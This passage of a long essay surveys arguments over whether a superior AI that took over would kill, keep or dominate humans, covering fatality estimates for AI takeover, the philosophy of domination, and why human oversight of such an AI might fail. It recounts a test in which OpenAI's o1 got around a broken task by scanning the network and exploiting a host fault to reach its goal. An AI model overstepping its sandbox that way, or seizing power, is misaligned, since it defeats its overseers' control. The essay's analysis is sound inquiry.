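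*Self-interest* in a working ecosystem is the motive least likely to carry over to an AI. People who destroy forests and poison rivers eventually harm themselves, which gives them some reason to stop. An AI would need electricity, materials and a way to cool its computers, but it could manage without breathable air or the crops that bees pollinate.

### How much care would be enough?

None of these motives would have to be strong if keeping humans took few enough resources. Nate Soares and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, argued about this in 2023.

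In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares argues that an AI indifferent to people would still destroy them. He repeats Yudkowsky's remark that the AI wouldn't hate or love you, but "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". Living things also contain energy. A common reply is that the AI could get far more energy from the Sun, but Soares points out that it could use both, and that Earth would freeze if it took the Sun's light. The AI would also have a reason to get rid of people because they might build another superintelligence that could challenge it.

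Christiano agreed that an AI takeover could easily kill billions, but he put the chance at more like 50% than 99%. He criticized Soares for not giving any quantities, and estimated that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. With so little to gain, even a faint preference about what happened to humans could determine whether the AI killed them.

A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Christiano noted that people would spend much more than that to preserve the environment, help aliens, or respect gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He thought an AI's preferences would probably be messy too. He knew of no plausible account of AI psychology that could make us confident an AI would care nothing about the civilization that created it.

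Soares conceded in reply that it was moderately likely an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans, but he expected it to build an improved imitation, which he counted as killing us. He also allowed that humanity might get a small future on a spare asteroid, or in a zoo run by aliens who had bought our stored minds from the AI. He said his post was only about an AI with no concern for us at all, and he added a note at the top to clarify this.

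Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, sided with Christiano. He argued that most people care more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies, so it is misleading to tell them that death is nearly certain if it isn't. In response to Soares's point about rival AIs, he said an AI could prevent people from building a rival without killing them, because several superintelligent police for each person would take few resources compared with keeping the person alive. This might help humans survive, but they would live under close supervision.

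Christiano and Soares disagreed mainly about how likely an AI would be to care slightly about humans, and whether that care would be directed at actual people. Neither thought humans would be safe with an AI that didn't care about them at all.

### The price of sunlight

Yudkowsky's 2024 essay is about a more popular argument, that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Part of that argument is correct, because Earth uses very little of the Sun's light. Sunlight spreads out over a sphere whose radius *d* is the distance from the Sun to Earth, about 150 billion metres. Earth blocks a disc with a radius *R* of about 6.4 million metres. Its share of the light is therefore

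π*R*² / 4π*d*² = *R*² / 4*d*² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ of them. If an AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a *Dyson sphere*), it could leave a gap for Earth and lose less than one part in two billion of the Sun's output.

Yudkowsky compares this with asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, for $77. Arnault had about $170 billion, so $77 was the same tiny fraction of his wealth, but he wouldn't send it to you, because being able to afford it easily doesn't give him a reason to.

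Suppose an AI would have to give up a share *c* of everything it could otherwise achieve in order to spare Earth, and suppose it values Earth's survival at *w* on the same scale. It will spare Earth only if *w* is greater than *c*. This condition is easier to meet when *c* is small, but if *w* is zero, the AI will not give up even a tiny share to spare Earth.

Several readers disliked the choice of Arnault, who has given large sums to charity. One estimated his donations at about $100 million, and another thought he would probably pay $77 to save a harmless alien species from extinction. Humans would also be asking to keep something they already had, which seems easier to grant than a gift. These criticisms of the example are fair, but they depend on Arnault having some human sympathy for others, and Yudkowsky is asking about an AI that might have none.

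An AI with a small *w* might also save people without saving Earth. Eight billion human bodies use about 100 watts each, or 800 billion watts, which is about two parts in a thousand trillion of the Sun's output. Producing food takes much more energy than the food contains, and people would also need air and shelter. Even if we multiply the figure by 1,000 to allow for this, keeping everyone alive would take only about two parts in a trillion of the Sun's output, less than 1/200 of the sunlight Earth receives. An AI with a *w* of one part in ten billion would therefore move people into shelters and let the planet freeze.

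### Would an AI want all the sunlight?

An AI with modest aims might be satisfied with a few power stations. Yudkowsky thinks companies won't build that kind of AI, or will go on to build others if they do. If OpenAI made an AI that ran away to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and make another. Customers want an AI that can cure cancer, which probably requires one that keeps going when things are difficult.

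His example is a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1 model. The model was supposed to break into a program and find hidden text, but a fault in the test kept the program from starting. The model scanned the network, found another fault that let it control the programs on the host machine, and started a new copy of the target program with an instruction to print the text. Training had rewarded it for solving hard problems by checking its work and trying different approaches, and it did the same here.

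The example shows an AI persisting at an assigned task, which is very different from wanting the Sun's energy. A company could want an AI that works tirelessly on cancer and has no plans for anything else. Yudkowsky replies that an AI may have many goals, and if even one is open-ended, more energy will always be useful. Even a lazy AI might find it easiest to build an ambitious one to do its work.

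### Costs other than sunlight

An AI would probably begin its expansion on Earth, where the factories are, long before it could enclose the Sun. Christiano considers this early stage the more serious danger to people, because rapid industrial growth could ruin the climate.

Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts of power, nearly all of which ends up as heat. The planet absorbs about 6,000 times as much from the Sun. If an AI's industry on the ground doubled its energy use every year, starting from humanity's current level, then by a rough calculation it would produce as much heat as the absorbed sunlight within 13 years. A planet's absolute temperature rises with roughly the fourth root of the heat it radiates, so doubling the heat would warm Earth by about 50 °C. People couldn't survive that outdoors, however much sunlight the AI left them.

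The AI could avoid this by growing more slowly, moving its industry into space earlier, or sheltering people from the heat. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), published by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The expansion of the universe would put some distant galaxies out of reach in that time, but the AI would lose well under a billionth of what it could eventually use.

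An impatient AI would lose far more from a month's delay. If it valued everything 5% less for each year it had to wait, it would lose about 0.4% of the total value by waiting a month. That is around 4 million times a billionth, and a very small amount of care wouldn't outweigh it. But Greenblatt notes that impatient AIs might be less interested in taking over and more willing to make deals with people.

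Competition could also make it riskier for an AI to spare humans. The delay from sparing us hardly matters to AIs as a group, but an AI that paused for a month during a war might lose everything to one that didn't. Christiano thought conflict between powerful AIs was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Each rival might prefer to spare us but be unable to trust the others to slow down.

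### Estimates of deaths in a takeover

Greenblatt also expects that if AIs badly at odds with their developers' intentions seized effectively all power, about half of the people alive at the time would die. He puts the chance of human extinction in that case at about 25%. He calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, but he shows how he got the numbers.

| Cause | Chance that it kills everyone |
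|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% |
| The takeover itself | 5% |
| AIs that want to kill people or change them drastically | 4% |

In the roughly 75% of cases where humanity survives, he expects about 35% of people to die. That adds about 26 percentage points to the 25% from extinction, for a total of about half. He counts some changes to living people as deaths, such as an AI rewiring their brains to approve of it.

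Greenblatt's figure for industrial expansion depends heavily on whether AIs would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, which he thinks is about 85% likely. The motive might be their own, or it might come from someone else who offered them something in return, such as an alien civilization. He puts the chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough at 15%. Multiplying 85% by 85% gives about a 72% chance that most people survive the expansion. He raises this to about 75% because some AIs might not want to expand quickly.

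One reader accepted most of this reasoning but gave only a 10–15% chance that AIs would care even slightly. The reader thought that training good enough to produce real care for people would probably have prevented the takeover. With this lower figure, the same calculation gives about a one in ten chance that most people would survive the expansion. Nobody has evidence that could settle which number is closer, so Greenblatt's 25% is best read as the result of his assumptions.

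The AI's strength also matters. Greenblatt expects a weaker AI to kill more people during a takeover, because it would have more trouble winning or staying in power while they were alive. Humans would pose little threat to a much stronger AI, so the most dangerous period might come while humans could still resist.

### Made by people and trained on their writing

As Carlsmith noted, humans will help to shape AI, whereas chimpanzees had no part in shaping humans. Developers also train AI largely on human writing. Both are reasons, though weaker than they first seem, to expect AI to treat humans better than humans treat other animals.

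Developers can retrain an AI that behaves badly, but they can't simply write in the goals they want. Soares believes that making an AI care about us even a little, and keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as aligning it completely. If he is right, developers who fail to align an AI completely shouldn't expect it to be slightly kind instead. Christiano thinks some care might well appear by accident, since training is messy.

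An AI that came to care by accident might also care about the wrong thing. If it were trained on people's reactions, it might come to value signs of approval, which it could get more of by controlling people than by helping them. Some readers of Yudkowsky's essay worried that an AI with a distorted interest in humans could give them lives worse than death, leaving them worse off than if it had ignored them.

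Van Belle suggests that humans look after their parents partly because older people once passed on valuable knowledge, and doubts that an AI would feel a similar duty to its designers. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay argued that an AI might spare humans out of self-interest, because killing its makers could make it look untrustworthy to any alien AIs it met later. Another reader replied that a superintelligence might regard humans as a type of rock, with which there was no agreement to break.

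Training on human writing would probably give an AI a detailed understanding of what people value, and it might come to value some of the same things. Human writing is full of love for other people and arguments for their rights, but it also includes histories of conquest and descriptions of raising animals for food. An AI could learn from it both how people treat their friends and how they treat less capable species. Being treated as friends would be very good for us, but being treated as a less capable species might not be, and we don't know which the AI would choose.

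Van Belle suggests that an AI might treat humans well in the hope that its own, more capable successor would treat it well. But an AI might decide never to build a successor it couldn't control, or doubt that its successor would care how it had behaved. People who expect a superior AI have the same reason to treat animals well, but so far this has not visibly reduced the number of animals on farms.

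## Would well-kept humans lose something that a dog does not?

Suppose a superior AI found a reason to keep humans, and kept them healthy, safe and amused. Most people would call a dog with that life fortunate. Wozniak thought humans would be fortunate too, and Luck quotes him as saying that we want to be "the family pet".

Luck uses an analogy with flying to explain why it matters whether Wozniak was right. People board planes despite the small risk of a crash because they expect to arrive safely. They would stay at home if the best they could hope for was a hijacking that everyone survived. If life as a well-kept pet is bad for humans, and a superior AI can offer nothing better, building that AI is like boarding a flight with no better prospect than that hijacking.

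### What a pet loses by being kept

In *Do animals have an interest in liberty?*, Cochrane (2009) asks whether keeping an animal is harmful in itself or only when it makes the animal suffer. He counts something as in an animal's interest only if it makes that animal's life go better. A stag that fights its rivals is behaving naturally, but the fight does not benefit the stag if it dies of its wounds.

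Cochrane thinks liberty is good for humans in itself, and gives two examples. In the film *The Truman Show*, Truman Burbank enjoys his life without knowing that it is a television programme and that actors play his wife and friends. The other example is a woman brought up as a slave, who wants above all to serve her master and does so. Truman is happy and the slave has what she wants, yet most of us think they would be better off free. Cochrane's explanation is that people can work out what sort of life is worth living, change their minds about it, and act on their conclusions. Truman and the slave have that ability but no real chance to use it.

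Most animals seem unable to question their own desires. A dog wants food, exercise and company, but as far as anyone can tell, it never asks whether it should want them. It can pursue those desires in a good home, so keeping it there doesn't harm it unless it suffers as a result. Cochrane compares breeding and training a horse for show-jumping with breeding and training a child for gymnastics. Even if the training is gentle, the child loses the chance to be something else, while it is hard to say what the horse loses.

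None of this justifies small cages, because animals such as polar bears and elephants suffer without space. Liberty matters a great deal to them as a means to a bearable life. Cochrane also makes an exception for great apes, whales and dolphins, which might be able to reflect on their desires. Gorillas have reportedly expressed regret, though some experiments suggest that even great apes can't override their immediate desires. Cochrane thinks the law should give these animals the benefit of the doubt.

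If Cochrane is right, a contented dog is poor evidence about contented humans. We can judge how well a dog's life is going mostly from its contentment, but a contented person may be like Truman in *The Truman Show*, who doesn't know that others control his life.

Truman isn't a clean test, though, because everyone he knows is lying to him. Many viewers would object to that even if he could go wherever he liked, and an honest AI wouldn't lie to the humans it kept. The slave is a better test, but someone who thinks that only happiness matters could say she has lost nothing. Cochrane has no further argument against that person. He relies on his readers judging as he does, and most probably will.

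### Does the dog lose something too?

In *Why Animals have an Interest in Freedom*, Schmidt (2015) accepts for the sake of argument that freedom is only a means to an animal's welfare, but denies that a keeper can therefore ignore freedom and provide the welfare directly. He borrows an example from the philosopher Ian Carter, in which two people want to be teachers. The first can choose among ten careers, while the second can only teach or do nothing. Both will teach, so their situations look equally good today. But if they turn out to hate teaching, only the first can become an accountant. Extra options are valuable partly because nobody knows in advance which ones will be needed.

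Schmidt gives three reasons why this applies to animals. Their needs change as they grow up. People often don't know what an animal wants, and can't ask it. And animals do badly when they have no control over what happens to them.

His evidence for the last point is an experiment that Martin Seligman and Steven Maier published in 1967. They gave two groups of dogs the same electric shocks, but only one group could stop the shocks, by pressing a panel. The researchers later put the dogs in a box where any of them could escape a shock by jumping a barrier. The dogs that had pressed the panel soon learned to jump, while most of the others put up with the shocks. In 2016 Maier and Seligman concluded that they had misunderstood the mechanism. They now thought that passivity was an unlearned response to prolonged distress, and that dogs could learn that they had control. If anything, this makes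 the experience of control look more valuable.

Schmidt would like more dogs to live like Tommy, a dog on the street where Schmidt lodged as a student in Santiago, Chile. A family fed Tommy and he often slept at their house, but he came and went as he pleased, barked at cars, visited the neighbours and sometimes walked Schmidt home. He probably had a better life than many pets, but the pups that died on the streets of West Bengal had the same freedom. Schmidt claims only that keepers need a good reason, such as preventing suffering, to restrict an animal.

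Two of Schmidt's reasons for valuing freedom would carry less weight if a superior AI looked after people. The AI could ask people what they wanted, and it might predict how their tastes would change better than they could. People would still need control, however much the AI knew. But Schmidt notes that feeling in control matters as well as being in control, and an AI could supply the feeling by letting people decide things that made no difference. Anyone who thinks that wouldn't be enough has to say that freedom matters for its own sake.

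Wilcox (2021), in *The Intrinsic Value of Liberty for Non-Human Animals*, argues that liberty is valuable in itself for animals too. He imagines a horse called Florence on a nature reserve, where a devoted ranger plans every minute of her day so that she always has the food, exercise and company she wants. Florence could direct her own day without having a philosophy of life, but she never chooses when to run or which horse to stand beside. In the wild she would have come to want particular things, such as a swim in a certain lake, and on the reserve she never gets the chance to form such wishes. Wilcox thinks this is bad for her even if she is content.

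If Wilcox is right, a well-kept dog also loses something, and Cochrane has underestimated what animals lose by being pets. People under an AI like the ranger would lose what Florence loses, as well as the chance to decide what their lives are for.

Unlike the ranger, a superior AI might let people choose their own work, religion, friends and governments, and step in only to prevent a catastrophe. People could then make and revise plans all their lives, and most of what Cochrane and Wilcox object to would be absent. Anyone who still objected would have to object to the AI having power that it hardly ever uses.

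### Living by permission

Philip Pettit, whose account of domination Gheaus applies to parents, has spent about 30 years developing that objection. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), he traces it to ancient Rome, where a slave was unfree however much the master allowed. A person *interferes* with your choice by removing one of your options, attaching a penalty to it, deceiving you about it, or credibly threatening to do one of these things. Domination requires only the power to interfere at will. Pettit's example is an employer who could fire you for speaking about politics but lets you speak at election time, so you can say what you like only because your employer permits it.

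Writers in this tradition call such power *arbitrary*. Pettit means that nothing checks the power, whether its holder uses it well or badly. A master who made only wise decisions would still have arbitrary power over his slaves.

Pettit asks for protection only in the *basic liberties*, the choices that matter most for living well in a given society and that everyone can exercise at the same time. They include speaking, associating with others, moving house and making contracts. The protection can be imperfect, as long as people can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to anyone because of that person's power to interfere. He calls this the *eyeball test*.

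In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit (2019) agree that a slave may be better off with a kindly master than with a cruel one, but they insist that something outside the master's own goodwill has to restrain him.

Some philosophers, including Carter and Matthew Kramer, think this misdescribes the problem. On their view, a slave is unfree largely because masters are so likely to interfere, and a power that will almost certainly never be used takes away almost no freedom. Lovett and Pettit reply that people need protection even in the unlikely case that the powerful change their minds. The disagreement would matter far more with a reliably benevolent AI than with human masters, whose goodwill is never very reliable. People under such an AI might be freer than they are today by Carter and Kramer's measure, but by Pettit's they would all be unfree because they would depend on its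 permission.

The dog is in a different position. Schmidt doubts that animals care about unused power over them, and it is hard to see how they could, since a dog can't resent a decision its owner never makes. *Neo-Republicanism as a Route to Animal Non-Domination* argues for freeing animals from human domination without cutting them off from people. But its case would have to rest on what owners do to animals, or might do, because a dog with a reliably kind owner doesn't feel inferior.

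People mind being in someone else's power, and often change their behaviour because of it. Sparrow points out that many women and employees know what it is like to study the moods of someone powerful and avoid provoking that person. He expects humans to try to please an AI much as dogs try to please us, and to find it hard to make plans while wondering how the AI will react. Pettit holds that people can be unfree without knowing it, like someone who discovers years later that another person had power over them all along. On his view, a tactful AI that hid its power might spare people the worry but wouldn't make them free.

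Pettit's 2026 paper is mainly a reply to the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who thinks the real evil is being another person's inferior. As Pettit describes it, Kolodny's view would support only a weak objection to an AI's power over humans. Inferiority in his sense requires two natural persons in a genuine relationship, and an AI isn't a natural person. The stronger party can also end the inferiority by declining to use its power or take any pride in it, which a modest AI might do. Kolodny accepts that being subject to an alien power can be objectionable, but considers it a lesser complaint.

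### Sparrow's case against friendly AI

Sparrow applies Pettit's theory to AI. Luck sets his argument out in numbered steps, which come to this:

1. We should want to be free.
2. If we should want to be free, we should not want anything to dominate us.
3. Even a friendly superior AI would dominate us.
4. So we should not want a friendly superior AI to exist.

Hardly anyone would reject the first premise outright, and the second follows from what Pettit means by freedom. Sparrow therefore concentrates on the third and considers several ways an AI might avoid dominating people.

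A superior AI might interfere with people only for their benefit, but so might a benevolent dictator. It might instead ask people what they want and carry out their decisions, as civil servants do for a government. Sparrow thinks this idea has some merit, but he says that power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason". The powerful have to give reasons that people accept, and they have to lose if people reject those reasons. Citizens can vote a government out and, as a last resort, overthrow it. Nobody could overthrow a superior AI, so people would still depend on its kindness to be heard.

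The hardest case is an AI that is guaranteed never to want to harm us. Sparrow admits that this case stretches our ideas about freedom to their limits. But he says that such an AI could still harm us if it wanted to, so we would depend on what it wanted. In his view, we would be free only if its design made it unable to want to act against our interests. His answers for the different kinds of AI are as follows.

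| The AI | Would people be free? |
|---|---|
| Interferes only for their benefit | No |
| Does what they ask, but they couldn't overthrow it | No |
| Will never want to harm them, but could if it did | No |
| Can't want to harm them, because of its design | Yes, if such a design is possible |

The last two rows are more similar than they look. If someone guarantees that an AI will never want to harm us because its design rules out such wishes, the AI belongs in the last row. If the guarantee is really a very confident prediction, the earlier dispute over whether an extremely unlikely interference makes anyone unfree still applies.

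Sparrow doubts that a machine with such limits on its desires would count as a genuine agent. Luck answers that most readers couldn't make themselves want to torture a child for fun, yet they are still agents. That seems right, at least when only a few desires are forbidden. Sparrow's practical worries are more serious. He thinks developers probably couldn't impose such limits on a superintelligence, and that an AI with a fixed idea of our interests would be stuck with any mistake in it. Whoever designed the AI would also have had arbitrary power, while designing it, over everyone who would live under it.

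*Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) reports an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that algorithms that apply rules in government can't dominate anyone because they have no will of their own, although the people who run them can still dominate the public through them. This is plausible for a program that scores loan applications, but much less plausible for a superior AI that pursues goals over many years. Lovett and Pettit say that a company has an enduring will because it keeps to its purposes, forms judgements and acts on them. A superior AI could do that at least as well, whether or not it was conscious.

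Sparrow also uses the eyeball test, and says that looking into an AI's cameras is unlikely to reassure us that it considers us its equals. He says the test shows whether people *feel* dominated, on the assumption that they usually judge their position correctly. Pettit's version depends on whether they have good reason for fear or deference, which suits Sparrow's argument better, because a brave or spoiled person might feel no fear but would still have good reason to avoid displeasing the AI.

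### Luck's God

Luck replies by replacing the friendly AI with a God who is at least as powerful, knowledgeable and good, and who may never have interfered in the world. Everything Sparrow says against the AI applies to this God. His goodness doesn't remove his power, nobody could overthrow him, and nobody is his equal. If Sparrow's argument works, we should hope that no good God exists. Luck expects many people to find that hard to accept, including some who don't believe in God but would be glad to be wrong.

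Some people object to the idea of living under God. The philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote in *The Last Word* (1997) that he hoped there was no God and didn't want the universe to be like that. The journalist Christopher Hitchens used to compare life under God to life in North Korea. Readers who agree with them can accept Luck's comparison and still keep Sparrow's conclusion.

Believers have a different way out, because God's goodness is part of what they mean by God, whereas we could only hope that an AI had been engineered to be good. Much of our unease about a friendly AI comes from suspecting that it might not stay friendly, and we don't have that suspicion about a being who is good by definition. Luck could fairly answer that Sparrow isn't relying on this suspicion, since Sparrow calls even a guarantee of benevolence "cold comfort". The comparison lets us consider, as intended, whether power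 alone is so terrible when we have no doubts about its use, and plenty of people will find that it isn't.

Luck's other argument is a story with two endings. A friendly AI helps people develop technologies that transform humanity, and they gradually become decadent and fearful. To protect their luxuries, they decide to attack every alien civilization that has a superior AI or might soon build one. In one ending, the AI can't act against human interests, and humans destroy or enslave all other sentient life. In the other, the AI stops them. The second ending is plainly better, even though it requires an AI that dominates humanity.

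Luck concludes that we should want to be *optimally* free, meaning as free as we can be while a good keeper can still interfere when that is right. He finds a precedent in Gheaus's view that parents need some power over their children, though he accepts that adults aren't vulnerable in the way children are.

### What Luck's story leaves out

Luck says that people dominated by a friendly AI would lose some freedom and that the loss might be worth it. In the better ending, where the AI stops the attack, the aliens get nearly all of the benefit. Humans lost the power to decide such things for themselves long before the AI intervened.

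Sparrow partly agrees. He allows that in some circumstances we should consent to become an AI's pet, provided we recognize the prospect as a threat rather than a promise. Both accept that humans would lose something, but they differ on how much and how often the loss would be worth accepting.

The story is also missing a third ending, in which nobody builds a superior AI. In both of Luck's endings, humans become a danger to the galaxy through technologies the AI helped them create. Without its help, they might never have reached another star. Sparrow is arguing against building a superior AI, so his argument needs a comparison with a future without one.

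A better case for a keeper would start from dangers that humans face anyway, such as nuclear war or an engineered plague. A keeper that could reliably stop humanity from destroying itself might justify a great loss of freedom if the chance of that happening within a century were one in two, but would justify much less if it were one in a thousand. Estimates of this risk vary at least that widely, so Luck's principle could support either answer.

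The AI would also decide when to interfere. Luck thinks a parent who scolds a child too harshly should be left alone, while a parent who burns a child with a cigarette should be stopped, and he expects an AI to see more clearly than we do where the line between them falls. But where it falls depends partly on how much freedom is worth. An AI that valued freedom slightly less than we do might forbid motorbikes and whisky, and one that valued it much less might give everybody a timetable like Florence's and believe that they were optimally free. Luck isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of keeper.

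### Protectors that nobody can remove

By Sparrow's standard, people are unfree under any protector they can't remove, even one that never interferes and has saved all their lives. Luck imagines a distant alien civilization that could interfere with us but is too wise and kind to do so without good reason. If it exists, Sparrow would have to say that we are already unfree. It seems strange to hope, for that reason alone, that no such civilization exists.

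Thomas Simpson objects that Pettit's theory leaves everyone unfree whatever the law says, since your neighbours could always overpower you if enough of them joined forces. Lovett and Pettit reply that people who could join forces don't always have the power they would have if they did. Even if that reply succeeds, it doesn't show that people would be free under a superior AI, which could overpower them without persuading anyone to join it.

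States pass the test more easily, provided their citizens can control them. Lovett and Pettit rely on elections and courts for this control, and on popular resistance if a government goes rogue. Some writers in the same tradition also accept restraint by third parties who side with the weaker one. A second superior AI that restrained the first might therefore reduce the domination, although people would then depend on the second.

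Relations between countries are a better parallel. Iceland has no army and relies on its NATO allies, above all the United States. It could leave the alliance, but the United States would be just as powerful. Icelanders know how little a small country's wishes can count for, because Britain occupied Iceland in 1940 even though it was neutral. An Icelander could agree with Pettit that this dependence makes the country less free and still prefer it to having no protection.

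So the standard identifies a real loss, but it doesn't by itself settle whether we should accept it. Sparrow goes too far when he says that making AI friendly wouldn't make life as its pet any more attractive. Lovett and Pettit accept that a slave is better off with a kindly master than with a cruel one, and the difference could be life or death. Sparrow also calls the search for friendly AI a distraction. That might be fair if everyone who could build a superior AI had agreed not to, but if somebody is going to build one anyway, it matters a great deal whether it is friendly.

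### Would a cleverer AI be entitled to keep us?

People often justify keeping and eating animals by pointing to humans' greater mental abilities, and a superior AI could justify its treatment of humans the same way. Philosophers have already debated much of this, though mostly about humans who might improve themselves with drugs or gene editing. They disagree about *moral status*, which is how much a being counts morally for its own sake. A stone has none, and most people think a mouse has some but less than a person.

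In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), Allen Buchanan argued that anyone who can act for reasons and answer for what they do is a person, and that all persons have the same moral status. Ability beyond this threshold doesn't raise their status, just as a brilliant physicist has no more right to life than other people. On this view, even an AI far more capable than us would have at most the same moral status as us.

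In the same year, Jeff McMahan questioned whether moral status has to stop rising at the human level. If our mental capacities explain why killing a person is worse than killing a mouse, then killing a being whose capacities exceeded ours by as much as ours exceed a mouse's might be even worse than killing a person. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to explain why capacities make a difference below the threshold but not above it.

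Nicholas Agar went further in 2013 and argued that a moral status above that of persons is possible. Mice have a higher status than stones, and people have a higher status than mice, and he saw no good reason to think that people have the highest status possible. Buchanan found it hard to say what a higher status would consist of. Agar answered that this might only reflect the limits of our minds, since a mouse presumably has no idea what a person's status consists of either. But he argued that creating beings with a higher status would be wrong, because they might be justified in sacrificing ordinary people for their own benefit, much as people use animals in medical research.

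Cochrane's work on animals suggests an answer to McMahan. A being that can ask how it should live has a kind of interest that a mouse lacks, and answering the question faster or with more information adds no new kind of interest. This makes the ability to ask the question a less arbitrary threshold. It doesn't rule out Agar's possibility, because an AI might have some further capacity that we can't imagine.

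If an AI had a higher status than a human, that might mean its life should come first when only one of them can survive, but it wouldn't by itself give the AI a right to run the human's life. How to treat someone well also depends on what they are like, so a child bred for gymnastics loses as much under an AI trainer as under a human one. Cochrane denies that different capacities make humans superior to animals, and says only that the two have different interests. An AI that reasoned this way would have no excuse for treating humans like dogs, because it would see that humans make plans for their lives.

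Intelligence may not give a being moral status. Many philosophers think that a being with no experiences has no welfare to protect. If they are right, a superior AI that felt nothing would matter less morally than a mouse. Citing how humans treat animals would not help the AI either, because a precedent is only as good as the practice behind it, and few people would want to defend battery cages from the hen's point of view.

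Even equal status might not keep humans in charge of their own lives. Buchanan recognized that people of equal worth can have different rights, as adults and children do, and he shared Wikler's concern about a world too complicated for ordinary adults. An AI could regard us as its moral equals and still insist on managing our affairs. Jenny Hatch's parents presumably thought her life was worth as much as their own when they asked a court to put her under guardianship.

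## Could good treatment be made to last?

Suppose a superior AI treats people well, and the chance that it stops is 1% in any year, whatever happened in the years before. If *p* is that yearly chance, the chance that good treatment lasts *t* years is

(1 − *p*)ᵗ

If good treatment has a 1% chance of ending each year, the chance that it lasts a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. An American owner has roughly a 1% chance of surrendering a pet to a shelter in any given year. A dog that lives 12 years can tolerate that risk, but the same risk would add up for far longer over the time humanity hopes to survive.

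| Yearly chance that care ends | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years | Lasts 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically 0% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

People have been writing for about 5,000 years. To have a 99% chance of being treated well for the next 5,000, they would need a keeper whose chance of ending that treatment in any given year was about one in 500,000.

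### When one year affects the next

The formula treats the years as independent, like tosses of a coin. For an AI, that could be wrong in either direction.

An AI's goals could be far more stable than a government's. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) list foreign intervention, ageing and death, and technological or social change among the past sources of instability. An AI doesn't age, and a superior one would have little to fear from a foreign army. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that institutions enforced by AI could shape the future for an extremely long time. He compares this to asking the framers of the US Constitution what they meant instead of having the Supreme Court interpret it.

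Suppose people can't tell which of two equally likely AIs they have built. One will never change its goals, and the other has a 2% chance each year of turning against them. The risk in the first year is 1%, as before. But the chance of a good century is now about 57%, and the chance of a good millennium is 50%, because half the time people have the stable AI. A good century is also evidence that they have the stable one, and raises the chance of that from 50% to about 88%.

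A good record could also mislead people. An AI might treat them well while it needs them to run the power stations, and stop when robots can do the work. Nearly all the risk would then fall in a single year, and people couldn't estimate it from the 50 years of good treatment before it.

An AI's goals might not be stable either. If developers could store the goals separately from the AI's knowledge, it could learn new facts without its goals changing. But human values seem to be intertwined with habits and hunches, all of which change with experience, and a trained AI might be similar. In *Weak point in “most important century”* (Cold Takes), Holden Karnofsky, who argues that AI could lead to societies that are stable for billions of years, calls this one of the weakest parts of his case.

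The formula also assumes that good treatment never returns once it ends. For human dependants it sometimes does, as when Congress restored the status of the Menominee. If care ends with a probability of *p* each year and, once lost, returns with a probability of *r*, then in the long run the dependant has it for a share of years equal to

*r* / (*p* + *r*)

With *p* at 1% and *r* at 10%, that is about 91%. This figure doesn't help anyone who lives through a bad decade, and it doesn't apply to a species that dies out in one. But it means that a safeguard can help either by making good treatment less likely to end or by making it more likely to come back.

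### A third party stronger than the keeper

A court can remove a child from a dangerous home, and knowing this probably restrains some parents. The authorities can also take a starving dog from its owner, though this is a weaker safeguard.

By definition, nobody could police a superior AI. People might build a second, stronger AI to police the first, but then the second would be the keeper and nobody could police it. John Locke mocked a similar plan in his *Two Treatises*, saying that people who submit to an absolute monarch for protection from one another are like people who take care to avoid polecats and foxes but think it safe to be eaten by lions.

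A child avoids this problem because the state that protects her is made up of many people who need each other's cooperation. Judges depend on police they don't control, the police depend on politicians for their pay, and voters can replace the politicians. An AI that ran its own robots wouldn't need anyone's cooperation.

### Checks that fail together

Perhaps people could keep control by giving an AI only a limited job. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers an AI whose powers are set out in a constitution. It might, for example, watch for threats to human survival or check that countries keep their treaties. Human governments decide everything else, can suspend or dissolve the AI's role, and must regularly vote to renew it. Rost also assumes that the AI is at least trying to do its job.

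Even so, Rost finds structural failures on four of six tests. People couldn't follow the AI's reasons well enough to accept its authority, and they would still live under its domination. Its role would tend to grow, and if it broke down, everything that relied on it would break down too. The other two tests are whether people could hold the AI to account and whether they could correct it. Rost thinks better technology might make both possible, but says nobody has shown how.

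Rost uses central banks to show how oversight works when the gap in ability is modest. Few voters can follow an argument about interest rates, but a bank publishes its minutes, its governor answers questions from the legislature, and politicians can appoint a different governor next time. If the minutes are obscure, the questions and appointments still offer some protection. With a superior AI, these safeguards would all depend on whether the overseers understood what it was doing, so they would weaken together.

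Three checks that each miss one abuse in ten will together miss only one in a thousand if they fail independently. If all three rely on the same committee's understanding, they may miss the same one in ten.

Critics could say that Rost rigged the result by applying tests from democratic theory to an AI defined as beyond human understanding. Rost replies that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions. That is a fair answer, although the six tests aren't needed to show that humans can't revoke the powers of an AI they can't overrule. The point about checks failing together is less obvious, and it suggests that adding another human committee to oversee the AI might achieve very little.

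### A guardian nobody can dismiss

Powerful people sometimes step down. According to Roman tradition, Cincinnatus became dictator in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis and resigned after 16 days, though the office allowed him six months. Rost considers this the closest historical match to an AI that accepts correction, and thinks it worked because a dictator was only somewhat more powerful than his fellow citizens and had to live among them afterwards. Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC, and senators stabbed him to death a few weeks later. A superior AI would have no reason to fear disgrace or assassination.

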